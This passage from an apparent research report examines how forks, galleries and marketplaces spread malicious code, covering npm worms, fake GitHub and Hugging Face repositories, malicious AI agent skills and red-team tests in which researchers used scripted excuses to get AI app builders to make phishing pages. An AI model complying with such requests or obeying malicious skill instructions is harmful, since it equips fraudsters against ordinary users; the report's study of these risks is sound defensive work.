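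Miasma is the most important case. On 1 June, someone used a Red Hat employee's hijacked GitHub account to infect at least 32 of the company's packages, which together had about 80,000 weekly downloads. Unit 42 concluded that the attacker's program derived from the code published on 12 May. The methods match TeamPCP's, but any competent person who had downloaded the code could have used them.

If an outsider ran Miasma, the published code helped a newcomer carry out a serious attack on a large company within three weeks. If TeamPCP ran it, the best-supported case of copying between operators is one package with few downloads. The four packages that OX found had 2,678 weekly downloads in total, while a single package in TeamPCP's 11 May wave had more than 12.7 million. Anyone could get the code for free, but they still needed access to a popular project to reach that many users, just as someone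 who forks a UPS page still has to find victims.

Miasma's code soon became public too. *Le code source d'une des pires cyberattaques de 2026* (2026), an article on the French technology site Clubic, reports that the worm's complete toolkit appeared on GitHub after it had gone on to hit 73 Microsoft repositories in under two minutes. Repeating the Red Hat attack still requires hijacking an account like the Red Hat employee's, so the article goes too far when it says that repeating the attack now takes only the ability to clone a repository.

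By mid-June, the security consultancy NCC Group was describing the Mini Shai-Hulud worm as a publicly available tool for multiple attackers. The company still links the worm to TeamPCP with high confidence, but says attribution is getting harder as the code spreads (Salivio, 2026, *Mini Shai-Hulud worm turns public, NCC Group warns*).

In August, Aikido found ChainDrop, which TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* calls a Shai-Hulud variant. The attackers got in through GitHub accounts connected to popular packages. ChainDrop infected more packages than any other wave in the table, but most of those infections were probably the worm copying itself, so the total is weak evidence of how many people were using the code.

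*Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September Aikido found four new npm releases containing a Shai-Hulud program that investigators had already documented. The program had last appeared 111 days earlier, around 20 May, close to the antv wave. TeamPCP may have brought it back, or someone else could have saved the finished program from an infected package and uploaded it again without the source code.

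*Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) groups Mini Shai-Hulud, ChainDrop and an attack on the Tensorlake project as examples of one pattern, in which a worm steals publishing credentials and uses them to spread. The attacks do share this method, but that is weaker evidence of copying than shared code would be, because a criminal can learn the method from a news story and write a new worm.

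## How have forks and clones spread malicious code on GitHub and Hugging Face?

In May 2023, malicious packages appeared on PyPI, along with altered copies of popular GitHub projects that installed the packages on developers' computers. After PyPI removed the packages, the attackers began putting the malware directly into GitHub repositories, and by November they were doing so on a very large scale. Apiiro's *Over 100,000 Infected Repos Found on GitHub* (2024) describes this move from PyPI to GitHub.

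### Infected copies of real projects

Apiiro, which sells software-security tools, found that the operators took hundreds of real projects, mostly little-known ones such as bots for Twitter and WhatsApp, added malware, and uploaded the results under the original names. They then used a program to fork each infected copy thousands of times. Developers who used an infected copy ran code that collected their passwords, browser cookies and other private data.

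These forks spread more copies of one campaign's malware without giving anyone else the ability to use it. The operators may themselves have benefited from copying, though, because their malware was largely a modified version of an existing program called BlackCap-Grabber.

Apiiro detected more than 100,000 infected repositories and estimated that the total, including those GitHub had already deleted, ran into the millions. GitHub usually deleted the forks within hours, which made them hard to document. About 1 per cent survived, which Apiiro put at thousands of repositories. The 1 per cent is best treated as a rough estimate, since 1 per cent of several million would be tens of thousands.

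GitHub's system seems to have detected the automatic forking, not the malware. It removed the forks, but many of the infected repositories they came from stayed up, as did copies that the operators had uploaded by hand. At least one repository still showed thousands of forks after they were gone. A high fork count can make a project look popular, so the forking may have helped the operators even where GitHub caught it.

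Developers on GitHub occasionally forked a repository without realising it was infected, which made them both possible victims and distributors of the malicious code. Apiiro gave no number for these forks. They were probably a tiny share of the total, but they may have lasted longer than most because one person making one fork doesn't look like automation. Nobody has reported this happening on an AI builder.

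### The flood reaches Hugging Face

Nearly three years later, GitHub still has this problem, and Hugging Face has it too. On 1 December 2026, the software-security company JFrog reported finding 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces linked to 1,559 GitHub repositories, all promoting supposed game cheats, bots and similar tools. JFrog's researchers followed one of these lures, a fake tool for Roblox, and recovered a program designed to steal passwords and gaming accounts, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026). JFrog didn't observe what happened on a real victim's computer.

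One operator or group almost certainly ran the whole network, although its accounts looked like well over 1,500 separate developers. During the latest wave, a new repository appeared about every half a minute for 11 hours, and the accounts all gave stars to one another. Almost every GitHub repository had its own account, and all of those accounts were only weeks old. On Hugging Face, 175 older accounts held about 20 Spaces each, and the attackers appear to have hijacked some of those accounts from other people.

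A GitHub star is a bookmark that other users often take as a recommendation. The accounts traded around 340,000 stars, or about 200 per repository. heise's *3.1 million malicious fake stars discovered on GitHub* reports on an earlier study that found 3.1 million fake stars on 15,835 repositories, also about 200 each. Most of those repositories existed for only a few days, and the campaigns behind them promoted phishing, game cheats and cryptocurrency bots.

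| Count | Counted by | What it measures | What it doesn't measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100,000 | Apiiro | GitHub repositories with similar malicious code | Developers who ran the code |
| Millions | Apiiro | Estimated total, including deleted repositories | Copies available at any one time |
| 3,501 | JFrog | Spaces that promoted fake tools | Spaces that led to working malware |
| 1,559 | JFrog | GitHub repositories linked to those Spaces | Separate operators |
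| About 340,000 | JFrog | Stars that the accounts gave one another | Real users who trusted the repositories |

Both companies counted lures, not victims. An operator who can make a new lure every 30 seconds may make thousands because each one attracts very few people.

The Hacker News doesn't report whether the operators used Hugging Face's duplicate button or uploaded each Space separately. It makes little difference to them, since they already have the files. A fork button mostly helps people who don't, so restricting forks would do little to stop a flood like this one, though it might do more to stop strangers from reusing someone else's malware.

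### Malware that grew into a family

AsyncRAT is the best-documented example of malware that strangers took over. It is a remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control a victim's computer, record keystrokes and see the screen. A user called NYAN CAT published its source code on GitHub in 2019. In 2025, the antivirus company ESET published a family tree of the programs descended from it. ESET found more than 30 forks and variants, and saw AsyncRAT and its variants infect tens of thousands of machines in a year, according to CyberScoop's *AsyncRAT seeds family of more than 30 remote access trojans*.

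AsyncRAT itself borrowed from Quasar, another remote access trojan, which had been on GitHub since 2015. ESET concluded that AsyncRAT's author wrote a new program but copied most of the code that decrypts its settings, including an arbitrary value that two programmers would be very unlikely to choose independently. Capability can therefore pass between projects without appearing in a platform's record of forks.

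DcRat and VenomRAT were the most widely used descendants of AsyncRAT. DcRat's author kept AsyncRAT's design, which lets attackers add features as plug-ins, and used it to add webcam and microphone recording, theft of Discord logins and simple ransomware. DcRat is also better at avoiding security software. Some of its plug-ins are only pranks, such as opening the CD tray.

VenomRAT's author, who probably worked from DcRat, added so much that ESET could have treated the result as a separate threat. ESET kept it in the same family because the part that runs on a victim's computer was still very similar. The developers who made these forks mostly inherited the hard part, a reliable way to control a stranger's computer, and mostly changed what they could do with that control.

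SantaRAT and BoratRAT were both meant as jokes, and SantaRAT's makers admitted that they had "shamelessly ripped off" DcRat. ESET nevertheless found real attacks that used each of the two forks.

ESET told the forks apart using the settings stored inside each sample, which include a field for a version name. In about 90 per cent of samples, this field contained the fork's name or its author's pseudonym. Where it was blank, the researchers looked for an encryption value that people often forget to change when they copy the code. They also checked the certificate that the program uses to recognise its server, which sometimes still carried the name of the original fork. If these checks failed, they compared the code by hand.

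This method works because the developers were careless or proud of their work, and ESET notes that it mainly suits cases where nobody tried to remove the traces. It also affects the count, because changing only the name is enough to make a copy look like a new fork, and ESET found several forks that were little more than that. If someone adds features but keeps the old name, their version is counted under the parent. "More than 30" is therefore closer to the number of names than the number of substantially different forks.

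The number of forks doesn't show how many people operate them, because one author's fork may have hundreds of users, each with their own server and victims. ESET ranked the forks by the number of unique samples it saw in the second quarter of 2024, but one busy criminal can produce many samples, so the ranking doesn't show the number of operators either. The lesser-known forks were often the work of one person or group and made up less than 1 per cent of the samples.

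Even so, this is much stronger evidence that capability passes between people than anything on the AI builders. The forks appeared over several years under different names, one of them in Chinese, and some authors acknowledged whose work they had used. ESET argues that open malware lets even novices launch sophisticated attacks. That is plausible, but ESET studied the programs, not the people who ran them, so it can't show how many were novices. Novices would also have had to get the program onto victims' computers themselves, because AsyncRAT's code doesn't do that.

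In the older case of Mirai, courts identified some of the people responsible. Mirai hijacked internet-connected devices such as cameras and routers and used them to overwhelm websites with traffic. One of its makers posted the source code on a criminal forum in autumn 2016, and three young Americans pleaded guilty the next year to creating Mirai. Daniel Kaye, a British man who was not one of them, used the code to build his own network of hijacked devices. In November 2016 he knocked hundreds of thousands of Deutsche Telekom customers offline, and courts in Germany and Britain later convicted him of attacks. Other criminals have kept making new versions, mostly by keeping the basic design and changing which devices it can infect.

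### Published AI attack frameworks

The newest examples are AI programs that developers published for penetration testing, in which organisations pay people to break into their systems and find the weaknesses before criminals do. These programs can do much of the work with little supervision, and criminals and spies have adopted them.

On 30 November 2026, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, issued *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), which names five of these programs: ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments, and organisations that run critical infrastructure. It did not say how many incidents there were or how many involved each program. A spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected,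 according to Greig's *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026).

Of these cases, investigators know most about ARTEX. A developer using the name Autumn-27 released it on GitHub in July 2026 for authorised testing. Attackers were using it by August, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). The developer took the code down on 8 October and later wrote that the attacks ran "entirely counter to my original intent". *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published by Google's security teams on 30 October, gives advice on defending against it.

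The FBI found that ARTEX was still spreading through forks, versions adapted for particular languages or regions, archived copies and a paid edition. For *'The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere'*, Cox (2026) spoke to several people who were still offering it for download. Judging by the title of Cox's newsletter about the conversations, *I'm not going to remove the repository* (2026), one of them had no intention of stopping.

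Different operators used ARTEX for different ends. Microsoft saw prominent Chinese state-backed groups using it, according to Greig. The FBI describes financially motivated attackers who stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Several unconnected operators used this one public project in their campaigns, which nobody has yet shown for a project on an AI builder.

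The size of the harm is less certain. The FBI also links ARTEX to an attack on customers of a cloud backup service run by the software company ConnectWise, and wrote that it gave the attackers access to more than 2,250 other customer accounts. In the version that Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprinted six days later, the attackers only tried to sign in to those accounts.

By early November, researchers had also found more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles, the control panels for running the program, that anyone could reach over the internet. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a later count of 8,427 between 1 June and 24 November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the developer withdrew the code. These counts don't show how many attackers use ARTEX, because security researchers and professional testers run it too, and one person can run several consoles. Both counts also omit consoles on private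 networks.

The Chinese security company ThreatBook discontinued the open version of CyberStrikeAI, which it had bought only in late September, because attackers were abusing it. By then the program had more than 1,300 forks and 7,400 stars on GitHub. Independent forks were still online afterwards, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). The security company Kaspersky had described one campaign in which attackers used CyberStrikeAI against educational organisations in Africa and Latin America.

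The 1,300 forks are a poor measure of the number of attackers, because a tester, student or collector might fork the code, and an attacker can download and run it without forking it. Forks matter here mainly because they keep the code available after its owner withdraws it.

Attackers used Cairn for espionage as well. Greig reports that Amazon linked it to Chinese hackers who broke into several universities in Asia, and that Google saw it in intrusions at American aerospace companies. Less is publicly known about who has misused PentAGI and HexStrike.

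None of this establishes how many attacks would have failed without the public code. CISA says the frameworks give attackers speed and scale, not new methods or weaknesses to exploit. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) describes ARTEX as one example of a wider shift and distinguishes its traces from those of other AI tools. Companies that help victims of hacking told Reuters they had seen 30 to 100 per cent more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier, but nobody has worked out how much of the rise came from published frameworks.

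### The case for leaving the code public

A tester who uses ARTEX to find security flaws in a hospital's network needs the same program as an attacker who would exploit them. GitHub's *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024) points out that security researchers also need to study malicious code to build tools that detect it, while acknowledging that people can abuse such code. ESET's family tree illustrates the benefit, because researchers can recognise an altered copy much more easily when they have the original to compare it with.

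In March 2021, a researcher uploaded code to GitHub that demonstrated how to exploit serious flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software. Chinese state-sponsored groups were already using those flaws to break into servers around the world. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed the code. Many people, including researchers, criticised the removal, and GitHub changed its rules in response, as The Hacker News (2021) reported. GitHub published the new rules that June in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021), after a month of public discussion.

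Under the policy, GitHub allows "dual-use" content, meaning code that can serve both attack and defence, and assumes people who post it have good intentions. It recommends but does not require that they add a warning and a way to contact them. It forbids using GitHub in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, for example to deliver malware or control hijacked computers.

If attackers are abusing a dual-use project very widely and using GitHub to distribute it, GitHub may restrict access to that particular copy. It usually does this by requiring people to log in, and it removes the content altogether only as a last resort. Restrictions are temporary where possible, and GitHub says they aren't meant to purge a piece of code, or copies of it, from the site for good. (Separate rules cover the removal of a whole network of forks.)

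The infected repositories that Apiiro found plainly break these rules, because GitHub was delivering malware to the people who downloaded them. Attackers who use ARTEX, by contrast, download it and run it from their own machines, and their victims may never visit GitHub. The policy therefore treats a tool that thousands of people might copy and use themselves more leniently than an operator who spreads malware through thousands of copies. The owners of ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI withdrew their programs, but anyone who kept a fork could reasonably argue that GitHub's rules allowed it.

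Keeping the code public is defensible for a tool that many people use legitimately, though defenders could still benefit from it after a takedown. Established security companies can keep private copies. Students, independent researchers and small organisations are more likely to lose access, while a patient criminal can probably find another copy. The argument is weaker for AsyncRAT, which researchers may want to study but few people have an honest reason to run.

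The research argument for keeping malicious code public is even weaker for a fake delivery page on an AI builder. GitHub makes an exception to its allowance for such code on npm, which it owns, because people mainly use npm to install and run code. People also visit a published app on a builder to use it, and collecting strangers' card numbers does not test a company's defences. A researcher who wants to examine the project behind the page could ask the builder for a copy, so the builder does not need to let every user fork it.

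## Do template galleries and marketplaces spread harmful projects further?

A project can be public without anyone finding it. To fork the fake UPS page, a fraudster would have needed its link or had to come across it in a search. A gallery or marketplace removes that obstacle by listing projects in one place, where people can search them and copy or install one with a click. It also ranks projects and shows how popular each one is. According to *Computers Can't Give Credit* (2015), each project's page on Scratch, a site where mostly children make and share games and animations, shows its views, downloads, likes and forks.

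Popularity numbers also work as a recommendation. Someone who can't read code may assume that a tool with 200,000 downloads is safe because somebody would have noticed a problem. A gallery could therefore help a harmful project spread both by showing it to more people and by making them trust it. Nobody seems to have measured either effect on an AI builder, but criminals were trading ready-made fake websites long before AI could make them.

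### What phishing kits show about copying

Phishing kits are the closest older equivalent of forkable malicious projects. Merlo and colleagues (2022) compared the code of 20,871 kits that forensic teams had recovered from phishing attacks. The kits averaged nearly 9,000 lines each. As many as 90 per cent of them shared at least 90 per cent of their code with some other kit, according to the University of Ottawa's *Resources for the paper*. In 40 per cent of cases, the kits differed by fewer than about 1,000 programming words, such as names, constants and bits of text.

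Merlo and colleagues then linked the most similar kits to draw a plausible family tree. To check the method, they ran it on 235 versions of WordPress, the website software, whose real history is public. It got 73 per cent of the links right, and its mistakes came from mixing up small, nearly identical updates. Many kits are nearly identical too, so the individual links in their tree are probably less reliable than the overall pattern, which fits kits spreading as easily made copies with small changes.

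Like Ohm's 90 per cent for malicious packages, this figure doesn't measure how many people made copies, since one operator may put the same kit on fifty hacked websites.

Some evidence from elsewhere suggests that many different people use phishing kits. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* reports that Han and colleagues counted 643 kits and more than 470 attackers on a decoy server where criminals had installed kits. Since most kits are near-copies of another, hundreds of attackers are unlikely to have each written their own. *Classification of Web Phishing Kits for early detection by platform providers* (2022) describes kit authors as a much smaller group than the phishers who use their work. That is probably right, but the researchers assumed it to sort more than 2,000 kits and did not measure it.

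With phishing kits, one person's malicious project very probably equips many other operators. Nobody has yet observed this on an AI builder.

People who copy phishing kits can also be victims. *SOK* (2019), a review of phishing research, describes studies by Cova, McCalley and their colleagues, who found that some kits contained hidden code that sent the stolen data to a third party. The security company Imperva found such code in many free kits, and reports in *Our Analysis of 1,019 Phishing Kits* that it lets a kit's provider track the copier's campaign and receive copies of the stolen data.

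A kit's author therefore has a good reason to give it away, since each new copier finds victims at their own expense and risk while the author collects the data. A gallery would help such an author, especially if beginners can copy projects from it without reading the code. Projects shared on an AI builder could be rigged in the same way.

Hidden collection also makes operators harder to count. For example, the 20 email addresses that appeared in more than one kit might belong to kit authors who were secretly taking a share.

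Attackers still target other attackers. *The strange tale of ischhfd83*, by the security company Sophos, describes a set of GitHub repositories with malware hidden inside. About 24 per cent of them claimed to be malware, exploits or attack tools, and most of the others claimed to be game cheats. Someone who downloads one of the supposed attack tools to use against other people may only infect their own computer.

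### Marketplaces for AI agents' skills

The newest marketplaces list "skills" for AI agents such as Claude Code, which carry out tasks on a user's computer. A skill is a folder of written instructions for the agent, sometimes with scripts it can run. According to *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026), people use these marketplaces to publish, find and install skills. One of them, ClawHub, also shows download counts, stars and the results of security scans.

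Installing a harmful skill is different from forking a fake login page because the skill works like the teacher's quiz app, and the person who installs it is only a victim.

The marketplaces have grown very quickly. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports at least 67,453 skills on ClawHub, over 963,000 on skills.sh and more than 2.27 million on SkillsMP, which collects them from public GitHub repositories. Attackers began using the marketplaces early. On 1 February 2026, Koi Security disclosed a campaign on ClawHub called ClawHavoc, and within days the Chinese security company Antiy had linked at least 1,184 malicious skills to 12 accounts, one of which had published 677 of them. Publishing required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026).

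Several teams have tried to measure how much of a marketplace is malicious. Unit 42 cites an early estimate by the security company Bitdefender. *Technical Report* (2026) gives the results of a scan by the security company Snyk. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a study of two sites that index skills from GitHub. Paubox's *Researchers find thousands of malicious AI skills as technique spreads* reports a much larger scan from May 2026.

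| Count | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender, OpenClaw skills (the kind ClawHub lists), first weeks | Not given | Not given | About 17% |
| Koi Security, ClawHub, about 1 February | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
| Snyk, ClawHub and popular skills from skills.sh | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, skills.rest and SkillsMP, January | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| Zhao and colleagues, ClawHub, 20 April | 66,157 | 627 | 0.9% |
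| Scan reported by Paubox, May | Nearly 900,000 | Over 3,000 | 0.3% |

The highest share is about a hundred times the lowest. Much of the gap probably comes from timing and place, because ClawHavoc hit ClawHub when it was small, so a thousand bad skills made up a large part of the marketplace. The teams also had different standards of proof. Liu and colleagues flagged 4,287 suspicious skills, ran them all in a closed test environment, and confirmed only 157 as malicious after checking by hand. Snyk's researchers didn't have time to check everything they flagged, so their count of 76 is a minimum.

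Paubox's headline finding is a fivefold rise in malicious skills between March and May, but the number of skills scanned rose fifteenfold over the same period, so the malicious share fell from about 1 per cent to about 0.3 per cent.

Most of the malicious skills come from very few accounts. Two accounts published 552 of the 627 that Zhao and colleagues confirmed, and Liu and colleagues traced 54 per cent of theirs to a single actor who used a template to imitate one brand after another. Snyk's researchers saw attackers republish the same skill under new names and accounts, and counted each copy separately. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found that 607 of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub used the same trick, a request to install a fake required component, and concluded that they reflect a few large campaigns. This is the same pattern as in npm and PyPI, and it is not evidence that attackers adopt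 each other's work.

### Do strangers copy malicious skills?

People copy ordinary skills. Zhu, Guo and colleagues compared 137,470 of them in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) and found that 15 per cent were exact duplicates and 67 per cent closely resembled at least one other. In 95 per cent of the matching pairs, the two skills had different authors.

However, similar skills don't necessarily come from the same original. The method's largest group contained 61,651 skills, which surely aren't all versions of one original. Some accounts also exist to collect and republish other people's skills, but even without the ten busiest accounts, 56 per cent of skills had a close match.

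Zhu and colleagues searched this collection for ClawHavoc's malware and found 22 skills from three accounts that installed the same password-stealing program. Other people had published many closely related skills, but these usually contained only the harmless part. Both skills contained the malware in just three matched pairs, and some or all of those may be the attackers' own copies, since one infected skill appeared under two of the three accounts.

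The attackers seem to have taken useful skills and added malware to them. There is little sign that anyone else copied the malware. A stranger would have had no reason to, since an unaltered copy would still install the original attacker's program. The search covered only each skill's main instruction file, so it could have missed malware elsewhere in the folder.

AIR Security found many more copies in November 2026. Since July, an attacker had been posting "improved" versions of popular Claude skills that kept their original functions but also installed a trojan. The attacker's original account was gone by 26 November, but 487 public GitHub repositories still contained the malware, and 413 of them were forks, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026). The others were 51 repositories linked to a fake PC version of GTA VI, 20 belonging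 to real developers whose access the attackers had stolen, and 3 fake desktop apps, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *速查* (2026).

It isn't clear who made the 413 forks. If ordinary developers made them, this is the largest count so far of people unknowingly passing on a harmful project. If the attacker made them, it is another case of one operator copying their own work, like the infected repositories that Apiiro found. Both may well have made some of them. AIR's researchers suspect that the attacker inflated the 2,482 stars on five of the repositories. If so, the attacker might have faked forks too.

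### What ranking adds

In May 2026, a fake copy of an OpenAI release reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending projects. Its description copied OpenAI's almost word for word, but its files installed malware that stole passwords. The project gathered about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, according to *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) by the AI security company HiddenLayer. HiddenLayer thinks these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the project, 657 had names that fit one of two patterns typical of automatic sign-ups.

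The number of real people who downloaded it is therefore unknown, and could be a small fraction of 244,000. The fake activity probably helped the project rise in the list, where real people could see it, but nobody has measured how many downloads resulted from the higher ranking.

HiddenLayer also found six repositories that another account had uploaded two weeks earlier. They contained nearly identical malicious code that fetched its commands from the same address. Like a shared encryption key, this overlap strongly suggests a single operator. The people who downloaded the repositories were victims and did not become operators themselves.

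ClawHavoc's attackers inflated download counts and ratings on ClawHub so that their skills appeared above the genuine ones. *From Stars to Upvotes*, by Check Point Research, describes a scheme that did this across several sites, using projects with large numbers of stars, forks, ratings and downloads that probably came from networks of fake accounts. A fork count on a gallery page is therefore poor evidence that anyone has forked the project, let alone been happy with it.

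Some attackers let a project become popular before making it harmful. In August 2026, the security company Zenity described attackers who cloned real skills on skills.sh under similar names, waited for downloads to build up, and then made the skills steal passwords. One group of these skills had over 1.7 million installs, although The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* notes that this figure counts downloads, not victims. Many of the installs may have been real, but they reflected the popularity of the harmless version.

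Security labels have the same weakness. One of the fake skills that AIR found was still listed on skills.sh in late November with passing results from three separate scans. A user who checked those results would have trusted the skill more than someone who found it on an unknown website.

### How often does anyone copy a public project?

The best evidence for roughly how many projects in an open gallery ever get copied comes from Scratch, where every shared project is open to forking. Scratch calls this remixing, encourages it, and records which project each fork came from. In *The Remixing Dilemma* (2015), Hill and Monroy-Hernández followed 536,245 projects from 2010 for a year each.

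Only 7 per cent of the projects were forked within the year, or nearly 11 per cent according to an estimate from the site's wider records. Of the 37,512 projects that were forked, 31 per cent were forked more than once. The most popular had 658 forks, and the average was 2.14.

From these numbers, the total is about 80,000 forks. Roughly 26,000 went to projects with a single fork, which leaves about 54,000 for the 11,704 projects with more than one. So about 2 per cent of the projects received two-thirds of the forks, and 93 per cent received none.

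In the study's statistical model, a project with twice as many views as an otherwise similar one had about twice as many forks. Its maker's popularity hardly mattered after accounting for views. This suggests that a gallery's front page could greatly increase copying, but doesn't prove it, because projects that people want to copy would attract more views anyway and forks may bring visitors back to the original.

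Scratch's users were mostly between 8 and 17 and were making games. Fraudsters may be keener than they were to copy something that already works. On the other hand, a builder that leaves forking off unless the maker turns it on would probably see less copying than Scratch did. There don't seem to be published equivalents of these figures for any AI builder, so 7 per cent is a starting point, not an estimate of how often people copy fake bank pages.

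The Scratch figure is also compatible with the finding that two-thirds of skills resemble another skill. The skills figure counts originals as well as copies and includes any close resemblance, whereas the Scratch figure counts only projects that someone forked through the site.

### Where moderators could start

If copying on AI builders is similarly skewed, moderators could limit it by inspecting projects once people start to fork them, instead of every public project.

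If Scratch's moderators had checked every project in the study at its second fork, they would have reviewed 11,704 projects, or about 32 a day over the year, out of nearly 1,500 shared each day. Blocking further copying of all of them would have prevented about 39 per cent of the forks. If they had done the same at the first fork, they would have reviewed about 103 projects a day and prevented 53 per cent. The remaining forks are the first copy of each project, which no system that waits for copying can prevent.

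The checks would have to be quick, because about three-quarters of the Scratch projects that were forked within a year were first forked within 30 days. Moderators would also need to count forks across a project and all its descendants, because the odds of a fork being forked were about 2.2 times the odds for a similar original project. Otherwise a malicious project could spread through a chain of copies, none of which had enough forks to attract attention.

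Counting forks works less well against people who avoid the fork button. If someone downloads a fake payment page and uploads it as a new project, its fork count starts at zero. Matching exact copies would catch only people who upload the page unchanged, since 97 per cent of the matching pairs among skills with the same name were modified versions. Moderators would need to group similar projects, which would produce false matches.

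The approach also misses a project that steals from thousands of people without being copied, or one that a single capable fraudster forks once. To catch these, moderators need reports from victims and security companies.

Fake popularity is less of a problem for moderators than for users, because an attacker who buys forks and likes also moves the project to the front of the queue for inspection. The fake OpenAI repository was at the top of the trending list when HiddenLayer found it, and it spent less than a day there. The attacker behind the "improved" Claude skills, by contrast, had been posting them since July.

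## What does copying add when a prompt can produce the same thing?

Blocking forks protects people only if a fraudster who can't fork a fake payment page would struggle to get one another way. In 2025, Proofpoint's researchers needed only one or two requests to make complete phishing sites on Lovable, including the part that handles the stolen data. A criminal who can do the same has little reason to look for a stranger's project to fork.

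One objection is that forkable projects are a minor problem because a prompt can produce the same thing, so builders should concentrate on refusing bad requests. This is a good objection for simple fake login pages. Whether it applies more widely depends on how often builders refuse and whether a finished project is more useful than a newly generated one.

### How readily do builders make fake pages?

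In the best-known test, Guardio Labs' *VibeScamming* (April 2025), the security company's researchers played a "junior scammer" who can't write code. They opened free accounts with ChatGPT, Claude and Lovable and gave each the same scripted requests for a text message leading to a fake Microsoft login page. If a tool refused, they tried again with a prepared excuse. If it complied, they rated how useful the result would be to a real scammer. They then asked for improvements in five areas, including the page's likeness to the original, its hosting and the collection of passwords.

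A tool could collect up to 380 points, earning more the more it helped. Guardio converted the totals to a reversed scale from 0 to 10, on which 10 meant the most resistant. ChatGPT scored 8, Claude 4.3 and Lovable 1.8, according to The Hacker News (2025). Lovable must therefore have collected about 310 of the 380 points, and ChatGPT fewer than 80.

These scores measure more than willingness to refuse. Lovable got 19 out of 20 for hosting, largely because it puts every page online automatically, which honest users want too. ChatGPT's first page had no working submit button, so some of its apparent caution may have been poor coding. Early on, Lovable declined to store victims' details or send the text messages, but the fake page was already live. Later in the test it built the password storage, along with a control panel nobody had requested.

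All three products have changed since then, so the scores describe earlier versions. KELA was still quoting the scores in September 2026, and the benchmark doesn't seem to have a later edition.

Lovable told Proofpoint that in July 2025 it introduced a real-time check on users' requests and a daily scan of published projects. AlternativeTo's *Lovable launches Security Checker 2.0 with real-time AI risk detection* reports that the company's safety system was stopping about 1,000 projects a day that August. That figure includes phishing, malware, impersonation and other banned content, and it doesn't show how many bad projects got through.

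Guardio Labs' *Scamlexity* describes using Lovable to build a fake shop for testing AI web browsers. A single request produced a convincing "Walmart" shop with a checkout. SC Media, probably describing the same test, reported that Lovable gave no warning despite its new checks. One success doesn't show how often the checks fail, since they could have been stopping nine attempts in ten.

The evidence from 2026 is similar. Netcraft's staff made working copies of a postal service's page and a streaming service's page "with minimal difficulty", and both copies stored whatever people typed into the login form. Netcraft found that the builders filtered requests inconsistently. It never published the two pages, so a daily scan of published projects could not have caught them. In May, DeHarty made a fake Microsoft sign-in page in v0's free demo without opening an account, though v0 required one to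 go any further. The DeepSite pages that Ahmed reported on in November are another example.

AI app builders in late 2026 still make fake login pages for people who ask. How often they refuse is unknown, because these accounts cover only attempts that worked.

Builders also have a reason not to refuse too often. Requests for login pages are usually innocent, and a real company's page can look just like a fake one. Lovable's *Project Blocked/Taken Down* explains how to appeal if Lovable has wrongly flagged a project as phishing.

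### Can stricter checks make fresh pages scarce?

Some AI models are much less useful to a fraudster than others. In *PhishGen*, Ji, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models for fake login pages imitating Amazon, Facebook, PayPal and the bank Wells Fargo, often with wording designed to get past refusals. They then entered made-up passwords into the pages and checked whether they were saved.

OpenAI's GPT 4.1 refused about 5 per cent of 2,072 requests, and about 85 per cent of the requests ended in a working page. The later GPT 5 refused 19 per cent, and only 27 per cent ended in a working page. Refusals explain only part of the gap. GPT 5 often produced a generic login page without the brand, and sometimes sent the visitor on to the real site without saving anything. Ji and colleagues think this may be a way of holding back harmful behaviour, but they don't claim to know the cause.

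These models are now old, and the researchers tested them directly, without the hosting and extra checks of an app builder. They also refined some requests and regenerated thousands of pages when the first results were poor, so a fraudster who put in less effort would have done worse.

A fraudster who meets a refusal can try another builder, or one of the public copies of v0 that Bordjiba and De la Hoz found on GitHub. Fraudsters can also use "uncensored" models, which people have altered so that they rarely refuse. In the PhishGen tests, these models answered nearly every request, but fewer than half of their pages worked, even when the researchers openly asked for phishing. Strict checks at the better builders therefore wouldn't stop fraudsters from generating new pages, but they would leave many with worse tools, which would make a finished page on a good builder more useful to them.

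### Is a finished project worth more than a fresh one?

For a simple login page, copying usually adds little. Ji and colleagues compared the AI pages with 64 real phishing kits aimed at the same four brands. The kits worked 58 per cent of the time and the AI pages 39 per cent. But pages from three models did better than the kits, with GPT 4.1 reaching 90 per cent, Llama 4 79 per cent and Gemini 71 per cent.

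The kits' figure is probably too low, because 13 of them had only placeholders where the criminal's address should go, and the researchers couldn't tell whether they worked. Those kits aren't broken, just as a Lovable fork isn't broken because it lacks the original's secret keys. Without those 13, 37 of 51 kits worked, or 73 per cent, slightly more than for Gemini. The comparison is still rough, because the researchers judged the kits by where they would send stolen data and didn't run them in the same way as the AI pages.

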